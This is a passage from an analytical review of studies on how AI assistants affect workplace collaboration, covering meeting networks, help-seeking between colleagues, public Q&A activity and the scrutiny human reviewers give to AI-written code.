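Results also depend on how a study defines use. If a third of license holders were heavy users with a real gain of 7.1%, and nobody else changed, the assignment effect (the average across everyone offered a license) would be about 2.4%. Workers in the office trial spent 5.2 hours a week in scheduled meetings, so a 2.4% change would be about seven minutes, which lies inside the trial's confidence interval. A positive result among heavy users is therefore compatible with finding no clear change among everyone offered a license, even before allowing for how the heavy users were selected.

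The remaining difference is probably due in part to the population studied. Open-source developers mostly choose whom to work with and can easily leave a project. An employee's job determines her team and weekly meeting, so she can't drop four-fifths of her colleagues even if the assistant makes her more self-sufficient. I expect voluntary contact, such as questions to people on other teams, to change first inside a firm too, but none of these results isolates it.

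Coverage is the least tested of the candidate explanations, and its role is still mostly a guess because no study in the table assigned different levels of it. It might explain why the two workplace trials differ, but it can't easily explain why the GitHub studies differ from each other, because they concern the same tool on the same platform.

### Change through new teams

Averages can also hide differences between teams that existed before the assistant and teams that formed later. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, examined this in 117,211 papers that the journal PLOS ONE published between 2018 and 2025. The journal requires authors to state who contributed to each of 14 kinds of work, from the original idea to the writing. These statements show how many people shared each task, but not who talked to whom.

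The argument behind the study is that a language model supplies some of what a colleague would have added, so an extra person on a task becomes less valuable. Models may also make handoffs easier, for instance by explaining one person's code to whoever writes up the results. Both changes would let each scientist do fewer kinds of work, with less overlap between teammates. A new team can adopt this arrangement more easily because it has to divide the work anyway. An existing team has to renegotiate roles and credit first, and will do so only if the gain justifies the effort.

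The findings fit this account. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, participation in tasks fell below its earlier trend and scientists became more specialized. Both changes were much larger in newly formed teams than in established ones. Bianchini and Coroama counted a team as established only if exactly the same set of authors had published together before, so three longtime co-authors who add a student count as a new team. About 90% of the teams in the sample were classified as new.

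The raw averages show how much depends on the phrase "earlier trajectory."

| | New teams, 2018–19 | New teams, 2024–25 | Established teams, 2018–19 | Established teams, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members sharing in ideas and methods | 65.2% | 63.5% | 78.2% | 76.1% |
| Members sharing in analysis and experiments | 67.3% | 65.0% | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| Members sharing in writing | 76.6% | 77.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% |
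| Kinds of work per person, out of six | 3.17 | 3.15 | 3.68 | 3.64 |

Most of these numbers barely changed, and the share of new-team members who took part in writing rose. Some of this reflects new teams shrinking from 6.9 members to 6.4, which the study's regressions adjust for. But the claim about writing still assumes that participation would otherwise have risen more. Bianchini and Coroama tested for departures from trend by extending a straight line from 2018 to 2021. That line is unreliable for predicting 2025 because two of those four years fell in the pandemic, which they left out of their descriptive comparison because it disrupted collaboration.

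The study does not establish that language models caused the change. ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so there was no comparison group without it, and the researchers did not observe who used it. They argue that no other development fits both the timing and the difference between kinds of team, but acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the spread of these models from other changes at the time. They also compared different teams before and after, because only 213 teams published in the journal in both periods. New teams produced nearly nine times as many papers as established ones in 2018–19, so estimates for established teams are roughly three times less precise, and some of their apparent inertia could be noise.

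Still, the pattern suggests that a slow effect could arise even if no team changes its habits. Suppose people in a firm's existing teams have 10 close contacts each and keep them, while people in teams that form after the rollout have 8. If the firm replaces a fifth of its original teams every year, the average falls to 9.6 after one year and 9.2 after two. A panel study of the original teams would find no effect. Researchers can detect the decline by adding new teams to the sample as they form and reporting them separately.

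### Following the work from meeting to meeting

Most communication networks reduce each meeting to pairs of people, which discards what the meeting was about and which earlier meeting it continued. *Collaboration Signatures* (Zhu, Mysore and Sarrafzadeh, 2026) instead links the meetings themselves, using transcripts of 45,426 online meetings held at a large technology company from August to December 2025. An earlier meeting could be a predecessor if it took place within the previous 21 days, at least two people attended both meetings, and the people who attended both made up at least a third of everyone who attended either. Two four-person meetings with two people in common just qualify, because two of the six people attended both.

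A language model then compared the agendas and rated how likely it was that the later meeting continued the earlier one's work. The researchers attached each meeting to its most recent highly rated predecessor, which produced 6,065 chains and branching trees of meetings. When they checked 100 candidate pairs by hand, they agreed with the model on 98 and found the other two ambiguous.

The main subject of the resulting groups changed at 43% of the links between meetings, but about three-quarters of the participants returned whether or not it changed. Groups also had recognizable habits. The researchers built a profile of each group's earlier meetings from measures such as how long people spoke, how evenly they shared the time and how much of the agenda concerned future work. They used these profiles to match a later meeting to the right group among ten candidates on the same subject, and succeeded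 45% of the time, against 10% by chance. About two-thirds of the stable part of a profile came from the participants and the subject, mostly the participants, and the rest was specific to the group.

The profile gives a study of slow effects a baseline for detecting changes that a count of ties would miss. For example, one person could gradually take over the talking while the team kept the same members and the same weekly hour. The profiles also formed early. A group's first meeting alone was enough to identify its later ones 29% of the time, compared with 51% when all earlier meetings were used. That fits the idea that assistants have more influence on new groups, although Zhu and colleagues did not compare groups with and without an assistant.

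The 21-day rule would be a problem in such a comparison. If an assistant's summaries let a team meet every four weeks instead of every two, none of its meetings could link to the previous one, and the team would disappear from the network instead of appearing as one that meets less often. In the published data, 44% of meetings were not part of any chain, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. A study of assistants would need a longer window and a check on whether the share of unlinked meetings changes after the rollout. It should also process all the transcripts with the same language model, since an upgrade halfway through could by itself change the measured agendas.

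### What the records leave out

Logs of who wrote to whom record a warning about a serious bug and a lunch invitation as the same kind of event. Even a detailed map of the network may reveal little about the quality of discussion. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* cites work by Moy and Gastil (2006), who found in two samples mixed associations between network characteristics and how clearly people conversed, reasoned and understood. Transcripts provide some of the missing content, but only for recorded meetings.

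Email, chat and meeting records don't capture conversations in corridors and at desks. If a firm calls its staff back to the office six months after introducing an AI assistant, the recorded network will shrink even if people talk as much as before. Comparison teams help correct for this only if they return at the same time and react in the same way.

Assistants create a newer problem because they can write and read messages. Suppose an engineer exchanged 100 messages a month with a colleague before the rollout and 120 a year later. If her assistant now sends 40 of those 120 without her looking at them, the record shows a tie that is 20% stronger, even though the two people exchange only 80 messages themselves, 20% fewer than before. Records can also understate communication, since a manager who reads an automatic summary of a meeting may learn what everyone said without appearing on the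 list of participants.

Where the software allows it, researchers should record whether a person wrote each message, edited an assistant's draft, or let the assistant send it, and whether the recipient opened the message or saw only a summary. Several times a year, they can also ask a small sample of staff whom they dealt with in the past week and compare the answers with the logs. They need to keep doing this after the rollout because the assistant may change how much of the real contact the logs capture.

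### Privacy and consent

Communication records can identify a group even after names are removed. Zhu and colleagues identified which group a meeting belonged to from its style of talk alone at more than four times the chance rate. They therefore warn that interaction measures combined across meetings can reveal a group, and that managers could use them to monitor or rank teams. Their study relied on employee consent, used names only to match records exactly, and published only aggregates. Such limits also help keep the data complete, because people who think their manager is reading the network charts have good reason to raise awkward questions by phone, where the records would miss them.

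Consent is more complicated for ties than for individuals because each tie involves two people. If 70% of staff agree to take part, independently of one another, and researchers keep only ties between two participants, they keep about 49% of all ties. A participant with 20 real contacts then appears to have 14 on average. This is a serious undercount, but it need not bias the measured change over time if the same people take part throughout. If participation falls to 63% over the year, the same participant appears to have 12.6 contacts on average by the end, even without losing any. To avoid mistaking withdrawals for a slow effect, researchers can calculate every month's network using only people who stayed in the study to the end. They can then check whether those who withdrew had been losing contacts beforehand, provided their consent still covers the earlier data.

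## Knowledge sharing: asking a colleague or asking the assistant

Contact records can show that an engineer messaged a colleague, but not that she asked him how the billing code handles refunds. By asking, she gets an answer and learns that he knows the billing code, while he learns that she is working on refunds. Either of them can then send the next person with a refund problem to the right colleague. The exchange also helps maintain their relationship, which makes it easier for her to ask again or to tell him later that his design has a flaw. An AI assistant can supply the answer, but unless a colleague sees the conversation, it doesn't help colleagues learn who knows what or maintain their relationships.

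These losses would appear at different speeds. The engineer's knowledge of her colleagues' expertise goes out of date over months, as people change projects, but a good working relationship can survive a long silence. A study of the first month could therefore find faster answers and no harm, even if the team was slowly losing track of whom to ask.

Asking a colleague also has drawbacks. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes what earlier research calls the help-seeker's dilemma. A person who asks for help may get it, but she admits she couldn't solve the problem alone, may look less competent, and owes a favor. She also interrupts someone. Asking an assistant avoids nearly all of these drawbacks, so people might prefer it even when a colleague would give a better answer.

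### Substitution and complement

Colleagues may have less contact because they ask the assistant questions they used to ask each other (the substitution account). They may instead have more contact because the assistant frees time for them to spend together and makes each of them a more useful source (the complement account).

A total count of questions to colleagues can't show whether the assistant substitutes for these questions or complements them, because both could happen at once. Suppose an engineer used to ask colleagues five questions a week, three simple lookups and two about context, such as why the team abandoned an earlier design. With the assistant, she asks colleagues one lookup and three questions about context. The total falls by one, which looks like mild substitution, but she is asking two fewer lookups and one more question that the assistant could not have answered. The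 two accounts differ most clearly on the questions that the assistant can't answer. The complement account predicts that people ask each other more of these. The substitution account gives no reason for them to increase, and they may even become rarer if people lose touch.

Developers seem to divide their questions this way. *How does GenAI change when and how teammates talk to each other?*, a newsletter article from Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, summarizes a study that followed 30 developers for 5 to 12 days and then surveyed 131 others. In the survey, 51% said they now ask AI for technical help that they once would have asked a person for, and 71% consult it on how to implement an algorithm. For business logic and requirements, 65% turn to colleagues, and 50% do so to learn how the team did something before. These figures don't show whether developers ask colleagues more questions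 about context than they used to, as the complement account requires.

It is also unclear whether losing these quick questions has reduced communication between colleagues by much. Only 28% of those developers agreed that interruptions had dropped, and 32% disagreed. *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), another survey of developers, found communication within teams largely unchanged, with little or no reduction in meetings and email. But people mostly ask quick questions by chat or in person, so a drop in them would be unlikely to show up in meetings or email. In *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), a study of small Italian software firms, some developers worried early on that people would ask AI instead of a more experienced colleague. The study surveyed 27 people at the start and 17 later, but anonymously, so it could not track how any one person's view changed.

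The rise in connections at the European firm is still the best evidence for the complement account, although the trial there did not sort questions by type.

### What people say they would ask

Chow and colleagues tested the substitution account with an experiment on 248 American knowledge workers. Each participant read ten short scenarios about preparing a presentation due the same day. In some, the participant had done part of the work with AI, and in others without it. After each scenario, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback on the task. The study measured help-seeking as the average of the three ratings.

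The scenarios covered four tasks. The worker used AI either as a helper or to do the whole task, with or without access to company documents, and either privately or in a workspace that colleagues could see. This made 32 scenarios with AI, and there were four without. The researchers dropped ratings made in under ten seconds, which left 2,444 ratings.

Help-seeking was 0.24 points lower on average in the scenarios with AI, and the difference depended on the task.

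| Task | Change in help-seeking with AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | −0.41 | Yes |
| Getting feedback on the work | −0.26 | Yes |
| Getting reassurance | −0.17 | No |
| Finding information | −0.12 | No |

Interest in asking a colleague for information was already low without AI, so it did not fall the most, even though finding information is what assistants do best. Without AI, it scored about 0.37 points below reassurance, while brainstorming scored only 0.05 below. The assistant therefore reduced interest in brainstorming with colleagues, which people had wanted to do. Losing these conversations may harm a group most, since colleagues who brainstorm with the same model tend to arrive with similar ideas.

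Visibility to colleagues affected help-seeking more than any other aspect of how people used AI. Help-seeking was 0.31 points lower when the worker used AI privately than when she used it in a shared workspace. The scenarios with AI were split about evenly between the two, so shared use must have scored roughly 0.09 points below work without AI, and private use roughly 0.39 below. Participants explained that colleagues who could see the conversation would already know the context and would see that the person asking had tried. The scenarios placed workers in the shared workspace, so the study did not test whether people would agree to use AI in front of their colleagues.

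In the scenarios, giving the assistant access to company documents made no significant difference to help-seeking. If that result also holds for the European firm, its assistant's ability to search the firm's own records is not the main reason contact rose there.

The ratings may not be a good guide to behavior, because they measure intentions. Whether a worker actually gets a colleague's feedback also depends on chance, such as whether the colleague is in a meeting or they run into each other at lunch. There is no formula for converting 0.24 points into a number of questions a week. Each participant also saw scenarios with and without AI, which makes the study's purpose fairly easy to guess, and the first scenario was always one without AI. All participants used AI at work at least a few times a week and did not distrust it, so skeptics might react less. Chow and colleagues acknowledge the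 gap between intention and behavior but note that earlier work supports such scenarios as approximations of real decisions. The result is good evidence that using AI on a task lowers the wish for a colleague's input on it, but it can't show whether that wish keeps falling over months of use.

### Two weeks without an assistant

Researchers can study an assistant's effect on behavior by taking it away from people who already rely on it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations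 were about relationships or personal reflection.

The two accounts make opposite predictions here. Contact rose when people lost their assistants, whereas it should have fallen if assistants free time for other people. Relative to the one-day group, the fourteen-day group saw more people in person (by 0.18 standard deviations) and became less lonely (by 0.10). Time spent working did not change significantly, so the extra contact doesn't seem to have come out of work.

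An effect of 0.10 is small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to −0.01. Participants also knew what they had given up. The fourteen-day group earned an $80 bonus for complying, against $5.71 for the one-day group. The larger bonus might have cheered people up, although their general emotional state did not improve. In the fourteen-day group, 86% finished the final survey, against 74% in the one-day group, but the estimates were similar when the researchers reweighted the data to allow for this difference.

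The evidence that people had been asking the assistant instead of each other is weaker than the evidence that contact rose. When the researchers asked the fourteen-day group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked AI, such as a recipe or help with ideas for work. Another 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices, and 42.3% reported little or no change. Some of the effect may therefore come from spending less time on screens, which might also have happened if people had given up another absorbing website.

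In daily reports, the gap in social interactions grew by about 0.014 standard deviations a day over the two weeks. The study's design probably produced part of this growth. If the one-day group gave up AI on the first day, both groups were without it that day, so the gap had to start near zero. Even if the gap was constant on the other thirteen days, that first day would produce about a third of the reported slope. The rest could be a real effect that builds up as people without an assistant find out whom they can ask.

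Two weeks after the experiment, 442 participants answered another survey. The fourteen-day group was still less lonely, now by 0.16 standard deviations, although its members could use AI again. They also reported using it less than the other group, but the usage data that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. Perhaps two weeks was enough to revive some friendships or habits that then lasted. But nearly a third of the original sample was missing by then, so the increase from 0.10 to 0.16 is weak evidence that the effect grew.

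### Why withdrawal is not adoption in reverse

Withdrawal experiments can create a comparison group even when everyone already has an assistant. Zhao and colleagues expect such experiments to become more necessary as non-users become rarer. These experiments also take less time because they start with people whose habits have already changed, whereas a study of new users has to run for a year to observe a year of change.

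What it measures is slightly different, though. Let $W(s)$ be what a group does just after losing an assistant that it has used for $s$ months. A withdrawal experiment estimates

$$W(s) - Y_1(s),$$

which equals the effect of adoption with its sign reversed, $Y_0(s) - Y_1(s)$, only if $W(s) = Y_0(s)$. In other words, people who lose the assistant would have to behave exactly as if they had never had it.

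The hypothetical engineers were down to 24 questions a week in December and would have asked 36 without the assistant. If they give it up for two weeks that month, they might go up to only 30, because the weekly session for questions no longer exists, newer members never learned who knows what, and anyone with a hard problem can put it off until the assistant returns. The experiment would then find half the true effect. But the engineers might also go up to 45, because the team has taken on work it can't do without the assistant, and the experiment would then overstate the effect. The more an assistant has changed a group, the less reason there is to expect the group to return to its old behavior in two weeks.

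In Zhao and colleagues' study, the participants' friends and colleagues kept their assistants, so any indirect effect of that use on the participants continued. Removing the assistant from whole teams would reduce this effect, and comparing two weeks without the assistant to eight would show whether old habits gradually return.

Withdrawal can also test whether an effect grows with exposure, by comparing people who had the assistant for different lengths of time before they lost it. Loneliness fell more among participants who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while the time they usually spent on it each day made no difference. This fits a slow effect that depends more on time since adoption than on intensity of use. But early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. A firm that had randomly assigned its rollout dates could repeat the comparison without this problem.

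### A survey of desk workers

BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed just over 1,000 full-time American desk workers. For quick information, 83% reported turning to AI in place of a teammate, and 37% reported the same for routine conversations or check-ins, according to SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026). Only 20% said they habitually go to AI instead of colleagues, but 49% said teammates come to them less often because those teammates ask AI first.

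The last two figures can both be correct. Suppose three people used to bring a worker their questions, and each has a 20% chance of being someone who habitually asks AI. The chance that at least one of them does is $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%, so a minority who change their habits can leave half of a workforce feeling less needed. However, a worker who notices that a colleague has stopped asking can only guess why, and the reason may be something else, such as the end of a project.

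*AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026), a blog post about the survey, reports that trust and coordination drop by 20% or more when people start asking AI instead of a colleague. But the survey collected answers only once, so it can't show a drop, and the distrust may have come before the use of AI. It is also a single survey, co-produced by a firm that gains if employers worry about relationships at work. It is useful for estimating how common the experience is, but much less useful for determining what caused it.

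### Questions that everyone could read

When a programmer posts a question on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, other people with the same problem can find the answer for years, but they can't see an answer given in a private chat with an assistant. The number of posts on such sites is therefore a rough measure of how much people add to shared knowledge, and researchers can count posts going back to well before ChatGPT's release.

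The best current estimates put the fall in Stack Overflow activity caused by ChatGPT at between 14% and 25%. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) collects these estimates from earlier work. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found a 25% fall relative to other websites, but this figure also includes any decline that was specific to Stack Overflow and had other causes. Xue and colleagues (2026) compared questions within the site, which removes changes that affected all of it, and found an average fall of 14% that grew to as much as 27.9% over time. Their figure could be too low if ChatGPT also drew away some of the questions they used for comparison. An earlier version of their study reported only 2.6%, so the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

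Ibrahim and Zaki doubt the method behind such estimates. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities over the same months. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% in the first six months after ChatGPT's release, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. They then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community already had different posting trends. Communities for idle curiosity lost 18% of their posts relative to hobby communities after the release, but they had been shrinking at about that rate for years.

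This shows that drift can look like an effect on Reddit, but not that it did so on Stack Overflow. Stack Overflow's losses were largest for the most widely used programming languages, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), and assistants are best at those languages. A general decline in the site's popularity wouldn't be expected to reduce those questions first. The effect may really have differed between the two sites, since early ChatGPT was better at routine code than at tenancy disputes, and people go to Reddit partly to be around other people. But the growth in Xue and colleagues' estimate isn't necessarily a slow effect on individuals, because more people were using ChatGPT each month and the models were getting better.

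### Less knowledge or fewer repeats

Suppose a site gets 100 questions a week, of which 80 already have an answer there and 20 are new. If people take half of the repeats to an assistant, the total falls to 60, but the site still gets 20 new questions and the shared store of answers grows as fast as before. If every kind of question drops by 40%, the total also falls to 60, but only 12 of those questions are new.

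*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on which case is closer to the truth. The researchers used a language model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 Stack Overflow questions about the programming language Python from 2020 to 2025. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions had fallen from about 33% to 7%, and the share of advanced questions had risen from 15% to 54%. The shift away from easy questions was clear for popular topics but smaller and not statistically significant for rare ones. Easy questions about popular topics are the most likely to have been answered already, which suggests that many of the missing posts would have been repeats.

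But the total number of questions was falling. The share of advanced questions rose about 3.6-fold, so their number rose only if the total fell by less than 72%. The estimates of 14% and 25% don't show whether the number of advanced questions rose, because they measure ChatGPT's effect, mostly in its early period, rather than the site's whole decline over three years.

An easy question can still be new. When a software library comes out, even basic questions about it are new. If people take those questions to an assistant, it may answer badly because nobody has written about the library yet, and no public answer will exist for it to learn from. To measure lost knowledge, researchers would have to check each question against what the site already contained when it was asked, and also look at who answers. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026)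 follows the same Stack Overflow users over time but can't identify which of them used ChatGPT, and its sample leaves out people who joined after ChatGPT's release.

Comparable counts from inside firms, such as monthly questions in an internal help channel, are hard to find. They would matter more for teams than the public data do, because colleagues also learn who is working on what by seeing questions in a team channel. A fall in repeated questions there could relieve the senior engineers who answer them, but it could also leave the team less aware of who is stuck.

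The closest evidence concerns knowledge that spread without anyone asking for it. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a rollout in which more than 5,000 customer support workers received an assistant trained on the conversations of successful colleagues. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most. The assistant worked as a shared store of knowledge, probably a better one than a manual, since it passed on habits that the best workers may never have written down.

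### Experts who hold back

That success gives the best workers a reason to stop contributing. Ekelhart and colleagues trace what can happen when a support worker corrects an assistant's reply. The system logs the correction, a quality team approves it as a model answer, engineers use it to train the assistant, and the result carries over to a later assistant. If the worker leaves, the firm keeps a tool that her judgment helped to build, and she loses access to it. Ekelhart and colleagues argue that workers who expect firms to use their contributions against them begin to withhold what they know.

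Withholding would reduce knowledge sharing by lowering the supply of colleagues' answers, whereas substitution would lower the demand for them. Both would reduce the number of answers in a firm's help channel. Under substitution, experts should answer the remaining questions as quickly as before, because they have fewer to answer. Under withholding, more questions should go unanswered or get short replies that solve one problem without explaining the method.

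The evidence for withholding is still indirect. Ekelhart and colleagues cite research that links insecurity about AI to hiding knowledge from colleagues, but they collected no data of their own. Bad management could also explain the link if it makes people both insecure and secretive. An expert also has reasons to correct the assistant, since doing so improves the reply she needs today and one worker among 5,000 can hardly keep it from learning the job by staying silent. Withholding would protect her only if many of her colleagues did the same, so it may depend on what the group comes to see as normal, which could take a long time to change.

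A firm that plans to train an assistant on its staff's corrections could test this by telling randomly chosen departments about the plan three months before the others. It would leave the assistant unchanged during those months and compare how often experts in each group correct it and how fully they answer their colleagues.

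## Collective oversight: less careful reviewers or better-informed ones

Collective oversight, the checking a group does before it accepts work, depends on more than any one person's skill or trust. A team of excellent reviewers has weak oversight if half of its changes go out unreviewed, and a reviewer who distrusts AI may still approve its code when she is busy.

Oversight can weaken even when every reviewer is as careful as before. Suppose two engineers read every change and each independently catches 75% of the faults. Together they catch about 94%. If the assistant doubles the number of changes, the team may have time for only one reader per change, and the share of faults missed then rises from about 6% to 25%.

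### What code review records

Software teams keep unusually good records of their code reviews. When a developer opens a pull request, colleagues can see which lines would change. They can comment on particular lines (inline comments) and submit a review that approves the change, requests changes or only comments. The platform stores each reviewer's name, verdict and comments with the date. Researchers can therefore follow hundreds of decisions by the same people, and later repairs to the code may reveal what the reviewers missed.

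The records don't show how long a reviewer spent reading. Someone who studies a change for an hour and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as someone who approves it after five seconds. Review also has purposes besides catching faults. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) lists three: enforcing a common style, passing on knowledge, and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing.

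### Three reasons to approve more

Suppose an assistant writes much of a team's code. At first, 20% of the changes are faulty and reviewers catch 75% of the faults. If they never reject a sound change, they stop 15 changes in every 100 and approve 85. A year later they approve 94. Here are two ways that could happen:

| Per 100 changes | Faulty | Share of faults caught | Stopped | Approved | Faults that get through |
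|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 75% | 15 | 85 | 5 |
| Later, if the code improved | 8 | 75% | 6 | 94 | 2 |
| Later, if reviewers became less careful | 20 | 30% | 6 | 94 | 14 |

The approval rate is the same in both later cases, but seven times as many faults get through in one as in the other. With $f$ for the share of changes that are faulty and $c$ for the share of faults that reviewers catch,

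$$\text{approved} = 1 - fc, \qquad \text{undetected faults} = f(1-c).$$

The approval rate gives only the product $fc$, and many pairs of values produce the same product. If 12% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch half of the faults, they also approve 94% of changes, and 6% of all changes are approved with faults. Counting comments doesn't help much either, because reviewers find six faults per 100 changes in every case.

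A well-calibrated reviewer matches scrutiny to the real error rate of the work, and so may be right to read less closely as the code improves. Suppose ten more minutes on each change would raise the share of faults caught from 30% to 75%. For 100 changes, that is 1,000 minutes of extra reading. If 20% of changes are faulty, the extra reading catches nine more faults, at about 110 minutes each. If 8% are faulty, it catches 3.6 more, at about 280 minutes each. When a missed fault takes three hours to repair, the extra reading saves time at the 20% fault rate but not at 8%.

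A reviewer is habituated when she has approved so many similar changes that she checks new ones less carefully than the error rate justifies. Workload is a third possibility. An alert reviewer with 40 changes waiting may skim them because she can't read them all.

| | What lowers scrutiny | Scrutiny of human-written code | If the AI's code gets worse | If the queue gets shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
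| Calibration | Evidence of fewer faults | Stays the same | Scrutiny rises | Little change |
| Workload | A longer queue | Falls too | Little change | Scrutiny recovers |
| Habituation | Many similar approvals | Falls less, if at all | Scrutiny stays low | Scrutiny stays low |

Medical researchers faced a similar problem before AI assistants existed, because doctors override many hospital software warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested overload and desensitization to repeated alerts as separate hypotheses. Studies of code review also need to separate possible explanations, because overload, desensitization and better-informed reviewers can each raise the approval rate.

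### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by coding agents. The 11,429 reviews came from public GitHub projects between January and July 2025. The researchers divided each person's reviews, in order, into tenths, or deciles, of experience.

| | First decile | Last decile |
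|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Reviews that only comment | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and inline comments fell by 22%. Only 52% of reviewers became more approving between the first and second halves of their own reviews, while 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same.

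These are percentages of reviews, and GitHub lets a reviewer submit several reviews of one pull request. A reviewer who comments twice and then approves has an approval rate of 33%, while one who comments once and then approves has a rate of 50%, even though both accepted the change. Most of the increase in the share of approvals was matched by a drop in the share of comment-only reviews, so some of it may reflect fewer rounds of discussion before the same decision.

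To test whether reviewers had become more lenient with everyone, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7% of the time and human-written code 37.8% of the time. By June, the approval rate for agents' code was 10 percentage points higher than the rate for human-written code. General leniency can't explain that change, and neither can workload alone, which should have made reviewers less strict with human-written code too.

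About half of this 17-point swing came from a fall in approvals of human-written code, to 29.1%, which habituation to AI code doesn't explain. Perhaps developers gave agents the easy changes and kept the hard ones. Approvals of agents' code could also have risen because the code improved, as vendors updated the agents during 2025. The median size of agents' pull requests stayed the same, which suggests that the later ones weren't simpler, but they could still have contained fewer faults.

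Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of calendar time. In models fitted to each reviewer, the number of reviews completed so far predicted approval, while the date hardly did. But a reviewer's count rises with the date, and the median reviewer contributed only 17 reviews, so most reviewers provide little data for telling the two effects apart.

Their main argument for habituation is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They suggest that a calibrated reviewer would approve more often but inspect as deeply as before. I find this unconvincing, because comments mostly record problems the reviewer found. If the code were better, she would approve more of it and comment less, however closely she read it.

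The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. This time could include both waiting and reading. Because reviewers also left fewer comments, the increase is more likely due to a growing backlog than to slower reading, which suggests a heavier workload. Yu and colleagues favor habituation under a growing workload as the explanation, but they acknowledge that they did not measure the code's quality directly and that approving more would be rational if the agents had improved.

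### What changed in the comments

If reviewers were paying less attention, their comments might become vaguer or more repetitive. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, looked for this in 10,104 inline comments by the same group of reviewers. They used four simple measures: the variety of the vocabulary, the unpredictability of the words, the density of technical references such as file names, and whether a comment asked for something specific. None of these changed significantly with experience. The average comment was about 17.5 words long in both the first and last deciles. Reviewers commented less often, but their comments were about as specific as before.

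The researchers then used text embeddings, which turn each comment into a list of numbers so that comments with similar meanings get similar lists. For each reviewer, they averaged the embeddings of her earlier comments and of her later comments, then measured the distance between the two averages. The distance was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when they shuffled the same person's comments at random. The simpler measures had not shown this change because reviewers changed in different directions, and the average stays the same if one becomes terser and another wordier.

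This doesn't establish that anyone became less careful. A reviewer whose project moves from the login page to billing will write about different things. Several comments on one pull request will also resemble each other. Shuffling breaks up these clusters, so the real order would show a larger distance than a shuffled one even if her way of reviewing never changed.

A classifier used these embeddings to guess whether five consecutive comments came from the later half of a reviewer's record. It scored 0.74 out of a possible 1, while always guessing "later" scores 0.71. Some of this small gain may come from the method, because the classifier measured how far each set of comments was from the reviewer's first five, and the sets overlapped, so several of the early ones included some of those five.

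Language was also a poor early warning sign. Changes in how technical the comments were predicted later changes in approval at only one of the four time lags tested, although changes in approval did predict later changes in how technical the comments were. Yu, Liu and Zhang did not measure defects, so a firm using their method could detect that a reviewer had changed, but not whether she was missing more defects.

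### A company that moved review to machines

The software company that set out to double its output provides a longer record of a whole organization. He et al. tracked who reviewed its pull requests as AI came to write most of them.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Substantive human review (with a written comment) | About 39% | About 21% |
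| Silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |

The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers seem to be spreading a fixed amount of attention over more code, as we would expect if workload explains the rise in silent approvals.

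For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 by April 2026. If the earlier shares in the table apply to early 2025, the number with a substantive human review rose from 39 to about 65, and the number without one rose from 61 to about 245. Reviewers were therefore doing more substantive checking in total, but about four times as many changes went without it.

After the company set its target, AI-authored changes that people reviewed received about 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same authors, and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging or closing. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a similar result from 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. These comparisons are evidence against the idea that people approve AI code with little scrutiny. But reviewers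 could be reading AI code more closely than human code and still be reading both less closely than they read code a year ago.

The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo earlier ones, stayed roughly flat. This is some evidence that checking did not collapse. If a tenth of undetected faults led to reverts, a rise in undetected faults from 5% to 14% of changes would raise reverts from 0.5% to 1.4%. But that fraction could change, because developers can repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and faults in code that nobody reads may take longer to be found. He and colleagues do not rule out slower damage to the code or defects that reverts miss.

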